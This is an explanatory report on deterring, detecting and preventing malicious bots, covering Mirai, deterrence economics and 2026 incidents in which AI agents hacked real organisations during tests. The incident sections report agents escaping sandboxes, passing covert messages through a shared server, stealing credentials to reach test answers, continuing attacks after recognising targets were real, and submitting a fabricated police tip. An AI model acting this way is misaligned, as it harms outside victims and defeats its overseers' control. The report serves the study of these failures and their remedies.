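# Stopping malicious autonomous bots: criminal deterrence, technical detection and prevention, and AI systems that police other AI systems

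## Malicious bots and the ways of stopping them

A bot is a program that acts on networks or websites without a person approving each step. Many bots are harmless. Search engines use them to read web pages, and shops use them to track prices. A malicious bot attacks, defrauds or intrudes. It may flood a website with traffic until the site fails, try stolen passwords on thousands of accounts, or break into a company's servers and copy the customer records. Its operator is the person or organisation that launches it and sets its task.

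Police forces, companies and governments try to stop malicious bots by punishing their operators, detecting and interrupting their activity, and closing off the machines, accounts and software they need. These methods are older than modern AI, but since about 2025 AI models have run some of the attacks, and AI developers have increasingly used AI systems to watch other AI systems. How effective each method is depends a good deal on how much the bot works out for itself and whether anyone intended the harm.

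### From scripts to agents

The simplest malicious bot follows a script. According to *Bot*, a glossary entry by the antivirus company ESET, the operator can write commands into the program in advance, to run when certain conditions are met. Alternatively, the bot connects to a command-and-control server, from which the operator sends instructions during the attack. Either way, a person has decided beforehand everything the program can do.

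A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that run a malicious bot together. *Botnet*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes criminals who break into many users' computers and organise them into a network they control remotely. The owners have little reason to notice. Each device keeps working normally for them while it carries out the attacker's commands, according to *Botnet*, an explainer from the engineers' association IEEE.

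One example is Mirai, a botnet that appeared in August 2016 and infected home routers, security cameras and other household devices. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed it for seven months and measured a peak of 600,000 infections. *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, by Bursztein, a member of the same team, explains how it spread. Each infected device picked internet addresses at random and tried to log in with a fixed list of 64 factory-set username and password pairs, which owners often never change. When a login worked, the device reported the address to the command server so that Mirai could infect the new device, which then started scanning too. The botnet doubled in size every 76 minutes in its first hours and held more than 65,000 devices by the end of the first day. Sinanovic and Mrdovic (2017), who studied the leaked source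 code, found three parts (the bot, the command server and a loader) and a build script that compiled the bot for ten processor architectures, which helps to explain how one program could run on so many makes of device.

All this was done to launch distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of machines send traffic to one target at once until it can no longer serve its real users. Espinoza's *Introduction to Mirai* shows from the command server's code that the operator decided the type of flood, the target addresses and the duration, which could be up to 3,600 seconds. One such attack hit the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. Another, in October 2016, disabled Dyn, a company that translated website names into network addresses, which cut users off from Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Bursztein thinks the attackers were targeting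 gaming servers and that the famous websites were collateral damage.

So Mirai spread without supervision, but it did not choose its victims, and it could not break into a camera whose password was not on its list until a person wrote new code. In November 2016, Daniel Kaye, a British hacker, ran a variant that added an attack on the system internet providers use to manage home routers remotely. It knocked some 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline. Kaye said at his trial that he had only wanted to control the routers quietly, not to stop them working. Bots were therefore causing harm their operators did not want before AI agents existed, although Kaye had launched his to commit a crime.

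An AI agent is a bot that uses an AI model to plan. Given a goal, it works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a network scanner. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) uses a 1995 definition that lists autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. It also cites a more recent definition of AI agents as programs "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning plans that fit the situation when the same action can have different results. The recent definition better distinguishes AI agents from Mirai, which reacted to a successful login but never made a plan.

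In a September 2025 espionage operation, a group that the AI company Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude model to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people typed in a target and the agents took over. In one sequence, Claude spent between one and four hours mapping the target's systems, finding a weakness, and writing and testing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People still chose the victims, as Mirai's operators had, and held a veto at a few important points, but the program did nearly everything in between. The AI also made mistakes that a script would not make, such as reporting passwords that did not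 work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

A program that sometimes needs human approval is still a bot under this definition, as long as nobody approves each step. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree. An agent that stops twice a day for permission and one that never stops are both AI agents, but a measure that relies on catching the human operator will work better on the first.

### Criminals, states and rogue agents

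Who wanted the harm matters at least as much as how the bot works, and three cases recur in the evidence.

In the most familiar case, a criminal directs the bot, usually for money. Kaye admitted that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack a competitor, Lonestar. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a modern counterpart involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. AI agents did nearly all of the work when one of them collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours.

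A state may also direct the bot, as in the 2025 espionage operation. The operator can use the same tools as criminals, but works for a government and may never come within reach of the courts in the victim's country.

The remaining case is the rogue agent, an AI agent that is given a legitimate task and, while doing it, causes harm its operator did not order. In 2026, AI agents carried out intrusions that no human had asked for. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who says the agent did not go rogue but did what it was asked to do, by cheating. OpenAI calls the actions unintended and a by-product of the models' attempts to solve a test. The two accounts agree on the facts. Woodward objects to the suggestion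 of rebellion or malice, which the definition used here does not imply.

Criminologists have a similar scheme. Campedelli, following Hayward and Maas, distinguishes crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Bots that criminals or spies direct fall under crimes with AI. Rogue agents come closest to crimes by AI, though Campedelli separates deviant conduct from conduct that breaks a rule and from conduct that breaks the criminal law. Crimes against AI are harder to place, because an attacker can take over someone else's agent by planting hidden instructions in a web page or an email. For the purpose of choosing a remedy, a hijacked agent counts as a criminal's or a state's bot, even though the account belongs to an innocent party, because the attacker ordered the harm.

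*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, considers misuse and malfunction together and finds both growing. The two need different remedies. Fear of prison may stop a thief from launching a bot, but a company running a safety test isn't planning a crime that punishment could deter, so the law can only press it to take more care.

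### Deterrence, detection and prevention

The measures differ in where they act.

Deterrence means preventing an offence by making the would-be offender expect punishment. It depends on certainty, which is the chance of being punished, and severity, which is how heavy the punishment is. It has to influence the operator early, because the threat of prison can't change what a scripted bot does once it is running, although the operator may still decide to switch it off. With a rogue agent, deterrence has to influence how carefully the company running it tests, confines and supervises it. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. This supports some kind of penalty for carelessness.

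Detection means noticing a bot's activity and recognising it as malicious. Mirai was easy to notice. Researchers ran honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do. By its second day, Mirai accounted for half of all the scans the honeypots recorded for one common remote-login service. Once a bot is detected, someone still has to stop it by blocking the traffic, banning the account or switching off the machine. In the espionage case, Anthropic took ten days after the first detection to map the operation, and it banned accounts as it found them.

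Prevention targets a bot's ability to act. After Mirai, for example, Bursztein proposes that manufacturers stop shipping devices with default passwords, make security updates automatic and limit the rate of login attempts. These measures don't require anyone to know who the attacker is or what the attacker fears. But they depend on manufacturers to act, and they don't change the devices already in people's homes.

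Access control, the rules and mechanisms that decide who may use a model, tool or system and for what, is the most important form of prevention for AI agents. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) report in *When AI Agents Attack* that the company first gave it to a group of firms that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them, and in June added 150 organisations in fifteen countries. A developer can enforce such limits only while it controls the model. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, without the developer's supervision, and Casper and Mindermann estimate that the best of these are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models.

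These places of action overlap. A takedown, in which police or companies seize or shut down the servers, domains or accounts of a criminal service, removes the ability to attack and may also frighten other operators. Good defenses can discourage even an attacker who has never dealt with the police, because the attempt looks like a waste of time. This is usually called deterrence by denial. It still helps to keep the places of action separate, because a measure can succeed at one and do nothing at another, as when police arrest an operator but default passwords remain unchanged.

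### Attribution and AI policing

Punishing an attacker requires attribution, which means establishing who is behind the attack. Tracing a botnet's traffic to its source doesn't do this, because the traffic comes from hijacked devices such as other people's cameras. The researchers who tracked Mirai took apart every version of the program they could find, extracted the addresses of the command servers, and grouped those that shared infrastructure into 33 separate clusters. There were so many because Mirai's author had published the source code in September 2016 and other groups had started their own botnets. This method could show which attacks belonged together, and Kaye's confession later confirmed one of its conclusions, but it could not identify the attackers. Krebs spent hundreds of hours working out that Mirai's author was probably a student called Paras Jha, who later pleaded guilty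 in a US federal court.

AI agents make some of the old clues about who is behind an operation less reliable. Investigators used to reason that an elaborate operation must have a well-funded team behind it. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign, because lone individuals run campaigns that recently would have needed many skilled people. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, the ability to make agents and tools work together, rather than in technical skill. The account name may also mislead investigators. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's stolen access key to an AI service for about three weeks while they attacked other organisations. Large numbers of agents can also hide the people behind them. When Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January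 2026, more than 1.5 million agent accounts appeared within days. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that only 17,000 people were behind them, an average of nearly ninety agents each.

Attribution is different for a rogue agent because, even after investigators find the company that launched it, they still have no person who intended the attack. Campedelli uses the term "liability gap" for the difficulty of tracing blame from an autonomous system back to a user, owner or programmer.

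AI policing is the use of AI systems to find, investigate, constrain or shut down other AI systems. It is an obvious response if bots act faster than people can follow. The most common tool is an AI monitor, which watches another AI system and can flag, block or stop it. AI policing supports other measures rather than acting at a separate point. It can speed up detection, enforce access rules and help with attribution, which might make punishment more certain. Some AI policing is already routine. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage operation, which Claude had also carried out. Casper and Mindermann say that AI increasingly oversees AI inside the leading companies, and that the people in charge may therefore struggle to verify the oversight.

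Proposals for AI policing therefore tend to assume an aligned system, meaning an AI system that reliably pursues the aims its overseers intend. Campedelli describes alignment as following the user's goals, reflecting positive human values and staying robust under attack. When the user is a thief, the first two conflict, and an agent that did whatever its user wanted would help with the theft. An AI system fit to police others would have to refuse malicious users as reliably as it obeyed legitimate ones.

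### What the evidence has to settle

The practical question is which measure reduces harm, in which of the three cases, for how long and at what cost. An arrest may stop one criminal but not a state's operators. Duration matters because opponents adapt. When Mirai's author released the code, he announced his retirement, but others continued the attacks. More recently, Anthropic found Russian-speaking spies using AI agents that checked whether security products recognised their malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. A new detection rule that once gave defenders some time may give them very little against such an operator.

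Measures against malicious bots can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A detector with a high false positive rate, the share of harmless activity it wrongly flags, locks out ordinary customers, and restricting a model keeps it from honest researchers as well as criminals. Casper and Mindermann judge that the growth in incidents already shows that prevention alone is not enough, and they have added a separate line of research on how society can withstand the attacks that get through. A measure that doesn't stop every bot can still be worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes.

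## Incident reports: what autonomous bots have done

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Nobody at the four companies had ordered the break-ins. These are the best-documented cases of rogue agents so far, mainly because developers keep transcripts of what an agent wrote and did during a run. Criminals don't publish theirs, so the attacks they direct are reported mostly as totals and warnings from government agencies.

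### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

The trouble had started two months earlier, in training, when one agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online files that it could not reach, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent looked for a way out through the server that supplied software to the sandbox, but failed. Other agents soon worked out that they could leave files on that server for one another. One left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By late May, agents were using the server as a message board, and some had used what they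 learned there to reach the internet. An OpenAI team had seen signs of both by then.

On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test, saw that agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the server. Staff then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, tightened the rules and let the tests resume on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

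They wanted the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. They found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and shared these on a new message board. Between July 11 and 13 they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They went from one foothold to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over roughly two and a half days, or about five a minute. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

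Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI understood it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reports that a language model that sorts the company's security alerts had picked out a pattern among them. Staff then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) names Anthropic's Mythos among the models Hugging Face could not use. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the days the company would normally have expected, and the stolen credentials in the logs did not have to leave the company's systems.

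Even so, Hugging Face could not work out who the attacker was. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and guessed, wrongly, that someone had either tricked a hosted model into misbehaving or used an open-weight model without restrictions. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked on July 17 whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert about its own agents. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, which was the same incident OpenAI was investigating.

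OpenAI stopped the test, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and told the public on July 21. Four days later it halted all training and use of the main model involved. On July 19, agents built on a different model had found keys that earlier agents left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the software server, so ending a single run would not have been enough.

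The shutdown came 23 days after the June 27 alert. The alerts worked, and people investigated them promptly. But the decision to let the run continue was a mistake, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the message board meant. A more sensitive detector would have done little to prevent either problem.

### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next it had found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest from April. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that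 they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that built the exercises, so unlike OpenAI's agents they did not need to escape.

Three models were involved, and they behaved differently as evidence mounted that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company with the same name as a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of customer or business data. Its written reasoning shows that it continued all four attacks after recognising that the company was real.

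Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware, and the agent used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had noted that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The registry's automatic security checks removed the package.

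The third model, which Anthropic has not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself after identifying the company as real. Anthropic sees this as a hint that newer models respond better, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

Neither of the two victims that Anthropic initially reached had noticed anything. Anthropic itself had missed a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It discovered this one in August, in a set of transcripts that its search had skipped, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access.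 Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Outside testers found similar behaviour. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In these tests the models were deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the exercise, in ways that affected real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. This rate, about one in five, is one of the few in this area based on a known number of attempts. It can't serve as an estimate for agents in ordinary use, because the model had its cyber safeguards off and was given a hacking task.

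Meta's case followed a day later. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error that gave the model internet access. Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular made the error and credits the news site The Information with breaking the story. In NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) described Meta's statement as very brief and vague.

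Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that in May Google's Gemini models got into the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular, apparently without taking any data. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used publicly available credentials it had found. Each time, it withdrew once it determined that the company was real. Google knew by July but told the public only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it (Willison, 2026). Google explained that the model had done no harm and had stopped immediately.

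Counting Anthropic's fourth case, eight of these break-ins came out of exercises that Irregular built or ran. All three developers involved used Irregular's work, so a tally by developer makes the failures look more independent than they were. The simplest remedy would have been to check, before each exercise, whether the machines could reach the internet. Prosecution looks less promising, since some legal experts in Associated Press' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) doubt that a criminal investigation would get far.

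### A false tip and other actions on real websites

In September, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that the company's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models while it worked on safeguards.

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases in which Claude ran commands on a server with a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data available only for a fee or with an access token, and worked around the limits of its own web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

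Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its commercial models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

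Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police heard about the tip from Anthropic on October 7 and then discovered that their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

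An ordinary spam filter kept a fabricated witness out of a homicide investigation, and a package registry's routine checks had cut short the Mythos 5 attack. Neither defense depended on identifying the sender as an AI agent. The instructions failed because a list of forbidden actions covers only what its writer thought of. An AI executive who spoke to Bomey and Sabin compared writing such instructions to forbidding the doors and windows to keep in a teenager who can build a bulldozer and go through the wall.

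### Attacks that people direct

Public agencies reported a surge in attacks by people using AI in the autumn of 2026. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

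Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, at least a sevenfold rise in the daily rate. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports suspicions that AI played a part in many of the breaches, but the figure includes unauthorised access by any method, and a single flaw in widely used software could also cause a burst of reports. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

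None of this evidence would be convincing alone. Agencies in three countries place the activity in the same few months, which is better evidence of a real increase, though they may partly be describing the same attacks. It is harder to say how much of the increase AI caused. Breach counts also don't show how many attackers anyone has identified, and the certainty of punishment depends on that.

### What incident reports miss

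Unlike most of the victims, Hugging Face noticed what had happened. The victims in Anthropic's cases were unaware when it contacted them, and the Philadelphia police had a false tip in their records for almost three months. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, although it had the transcripts all along. An operator that keeps no transcripts, or has no reason to search them, would probably never find out. The published cases therefore undercount the real ones and come disproportionately from a few large developers that record what their agents do.

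These cases also come disproportionately from tests with the safeguards off. Anthropic maintains that the protections on its released models would have blocked the break-ins it disclosed in July, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about detecting the Hugging Face attack. If both are right, these cases exaggerate the danger from agents in everyday use. Outsiders can't easily check, because the companies hold most of the evidence and decide what to publish. Google thought its break-ins did not merit disclosure. Anthropic classed its July cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. That may well be correct, but it also suits a company that sells the models. Anthropic arranged for METR to review the cases, and OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The Hugging Face case is better supported than the rest because the victim had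 its own logs, which matched OpenAI's.

That match also established who was responsible. If OpenAI had not found those credentials on July 20, the break-in might still be attributed to an unknown criminal, despite more than 17,000 logged events and a capable AI system to analyse them. Investigators could also make the opposite mistake and assume that an AI agent ran an attack because it was fast and sprawling.

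Incident databases have these problems too, and add others. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and summarises them with AI. It has two entries dated August 6 that appear to describe the same Meta break-in. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered another company's internal systems. Anyone counting entries would record two incidents, one harmful and one harmless.

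The definition of an incident affects the count even more than double counting does. In September, Mills reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, when the public knew of dozens. The larger total includes any step an outside evaluator would consider problematic, including failed attempts and misbehaviour in tests designed to provoke it. Most of these incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, so a low rate of misbehaviour is enough to produce a total that large. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs of a test that offered no other way to finish the task. Both totals can be accurate, but dividing either by the number of agents now in use would not give the chance that one of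 them will harm a stranger.

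## The theory of deterrence applied to bots

Deterrence theory, which is more than 250 years old, is about people who weigh the consequences when deciding whether to commit an offence. Its usefulness against bots depends on how closely the people behind them fit that description. Daniel Kaye decided to commit an offence when he took $10,000 to attack Lonestar, but the OpenAI staff whose agents broke into Hugging Face made no such decision.

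### From Beccaria to Becker

The Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that a punishment is severe enough once its harm exceeds the good the offender expects from the crime, taking into account the certainty of punishment and the loss of the expected gain. He called anything harsher superfluous. He also thought that a small punishment people can't avoid makes a stronger impression than a terrible one they hope to escape. In his view, severe punishments lose their effect because people get used to cruelty and the body can only suffer so much. They can even cause crime, when an offender who already faces a dreadful penalty commits further offences to avoid it.

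Two centuries later an economist put the sum into algebra. Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person offends if the expected satisfaction, or utility, is greater than he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. He defined the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the offender's gain from the offence (including any thrill, valued in money), f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the utility he gets from a given income. He ends up with Y minus f if he is convicted and Y if he is not. Suppose an offence brings in $10,000 and carries a 10 percent chance of a $50,000 punishment. On average it is worth $5,000, so someone who cares only about averages will commit it unless he has a better use for his time. Becker could explain why some people commit crimes by their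 different costs and benefits, without a special theory of criminal character.

Economists call a person who cares only about average outcomes risk neutral. If the state halves such a person's chance of conviction (p) and doubles the punishment (f), his expected loss stays the same and the state saves money on police and courts. Becker concluded that if all offenders were risk neutral, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few enormously. He thought the cost of catching people was a promising explanation for why English-speaking countries in the 18th and 19th centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

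### Why certainty matters more than severity

Research on actual offenders mostly supports Beccaria. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research and concluded that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of punishment. In California, people with two convictions for serious felonies faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20 percent lower than those of a comparable group with one such conviction, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. In Florida, punishments become much heavier when an offender turns 18, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. In a randomised trial, however, the imminent threat of a short time in jail was a powerful incentive for people to pay their unpaid court fines. Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence can deter crime, but that adding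 years to a long one does little.

In Becker's model, the probability of punishment deters more than its severity only if offenders like risk. Someone who likes risk prefers a 1 percent chance of losing $500,000 to a 10 percent chance of losing $50,000, although the average loss is the same, so raising the probability deters him more than raising the penalty by the same proportion. Nagin's explanation does not require offenders to like risk. Someone who is arrested can lose his job, his standing and his family's good opinion, whatever sentence he later receives. If that is the main reason, it matters a good deal for bots, because an operator suffers none of these losses while he remains anonymous.

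Deterrence depends on how likely offenders think they are to be caught. The US National Institute of Justice, in a bulletin based on Nagin's work, warns that even very harsh punishment is ineffective when criminals think their chance of being caught is slim. Researchers agree less about how much the speed of punishment matters. Tyler (2024) ranks it behind certainty and ahead of severity, whereas Nagin notes that theory gives no clear prediction, since a person might rationally want to get a prison term over with.

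Police can raise the perceived risk by catching offenders after a crime or by being visible beforehand, and Nagin thinks most of the deterrence comes from visibility. In one of his examples, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply after German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, but fraud was less affected because it had never depended much on whether a police officer was nearby. Most offences by bots resemble fraud in this respect, so these results may not transfer well to the internet.

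### The operator's calculation

A bot lets one person make thousands of attempts. An operator's expected net gain from a campaign can then take this form:

net gain = N(s·g − c) − p·F

N is the number of attempts, s is the share that succeed, g is the money each success brings in, and c is the cost of each attempt, successful or not. p is the chance that the operator is punished for the campaign, and F is the punishment expressed in money, including time in prison. The formula assumes that the operator is risk-neutral and would otherwise earn nothing, so he launches the bot whenever the result is above zero.

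Suppose a bot campaign makes 10,000 attempts at $1 each, and 1 percent of them succeed, bringing in $10,000 each. The operator has a 0.3 percent chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $500,000. These figures are illustrative, and actual enforcement rates have to come from court and police records. The attempts earn $1 million and cost $10,000, which leaves $990,000. The expected punishment is 0.3 percent of $500,000, or $1,500, which reduces the operator's expected gain to $988,500.

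| What changes | Profit before punishment | Expected punishment | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | $990,000 | $1,500 | $988,500 |
| F rises to $330 million | $990,000 | $990,000 | $0 |
| p rises to 30% | $990,000 | $150,000 | $840,000 |
| p rises to 100% | $990,000 | $500,000 | $490,000 |
| s falls to 0.0115% | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |
| c rises to $99.85 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |

Removing the profit through severity alone would require a penalty 660 times as heavy. If a $500,000 penalty is equivalent to five years in prison, the required $330 million penalty is equivalent to 3,300 years. Becker's cheap policy of rare but enormous punishments fails here because, as Beccaria argued, a person can suffer only so much.

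Raising the certainty of punishment works better, but the crime remains profitable. A hundredfold rise in p, to 30 percent, still leaves the operator with an expected profit of $840,000. Even an operator who knows that he will go to prison comes out $490,000 ahead on paper, because the expected punishment can never exceed F. Certainty can therefore matter more than severity, as Nagin found, and still not be enough to deter him. Confiscation would help, as Beccaria's sum implies. If a convicted operator also lost the $1 million he had taken, a 66 percent chance of conviction would eliminate the expected profit.

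The number of attempts explains most of this. With these figures, each attempt is worth $99 before punishment, so a person who could manage only 15 would make $1,485, slightly less than the $1,500 expected punishment. With 16 attempts, the crime would become profitable. A law that deters someone working by hand therefore barely deters someone with a bot, because automation multiplies the gains while the state can still imprison only one person.

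This result assumes that p stays the same as the campaign grows, which may be too pessimistic, because more attempts leave more evidence. If each attempt carried an independent 0.01 percent chance of leading to punishment, 10,000 attempts would carry a 63 percent chance. The expected punishment would then be about $316,000, still less than a third of the profit. Sentences that grow with the number of victims would raise it further, but only up to life imprisonment.

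### Criminals, states and developers

The threat of punishment works only if the operator knows the risk, investigators can find him, and a court can reach him. Nagin describes certainty as a chain of probabilities that runs from apprehension to sanction. For a bot, the chain begins with someone noticing the attack. Suppose victims notice half of all campaigns, investigators identify the operator in 10 percent of those, police can arrest 20 percent of the people identified, and courts punish 30 percent of those arrested. The product of these rates is the 0.3 percent used above. Noticing every attack would only double that figure. But earlier detection also tends to preserve better evidence, and if identification rose to 40 percent as well, p would reach 2.4 percent. Better detection can therefore make punishment more likely, but the arrest and punishment rates limit how much.

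A criminal working for money in a country with cooperative police comes closest to the offender in the model. Scholars disagree about how easily investigators can find him. *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Maimon, 2020) describes one camp that expects threats to fail online because offenders are anonymous and learn by trial and error that they rarely get caught. Another camp holds that investigators can identify attackers, though with difficulty. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2017) treats attribution, or identifying an attacker, as a matter of degree. An attacker can't be sure how good the other side's investigators are, and this doubt may deter him a little even when they couldn't prove a case in court. *Future Crime* (Do and Selvadurai, 2025) adds automation and cross-border activity to anonymity as obstacles to an investigation.

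AI agents probably strengthen deterrence in some ways and weaken it in others. An operator who rents a model from its developer leaves behind an account, a payment and often a transcript, unless he has stolen someone else's access. An operator who runs an open-weight model on his own machine leaves none of these with a developer. Agents also make crime accessible to beginners, who may know little about the law. *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research* (Siponen, Soliman and Vance, 2022) points out that the theory requires authorities to communicate both the prohibition and the punishment clearly. The paper reviews 67 empirical studies that applied the theory to information security, and finds full support in 26, partial support in 27 and none in 14. Most of the studies were about employees and relied on surveys, so they are weak evidence about professional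 criminals, but they suggest that deterrence can't be taken for granted even when an employer knows who everyone is.

The model fits a state's operators badly, because foreign courts can rarely punish them and their government's gain may be a rival's military plans, which have no obvious price. Governments can still threaten each other, and Nye lists responses from diplomatic and economic measures to cyberattacks and physical force. These threats also require reliably identifying the attacker. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, but retaliating against Russia would have punished the wrong party, because US prosecutors later identified the thieves as a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

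Nye adds that a government may hold back because an attack would damage its own economy. China depends on trade with the countries it might attack, while North Korea has much less to lose. Such considerations would not matter to a thief, so a policy that deters states may have no effect on criminals, and vice versa.

With a rogue agent, the sum has no offender in it. A penalty can only make the company that runs the agent more careful.

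### Whether an AI agent could be deterred

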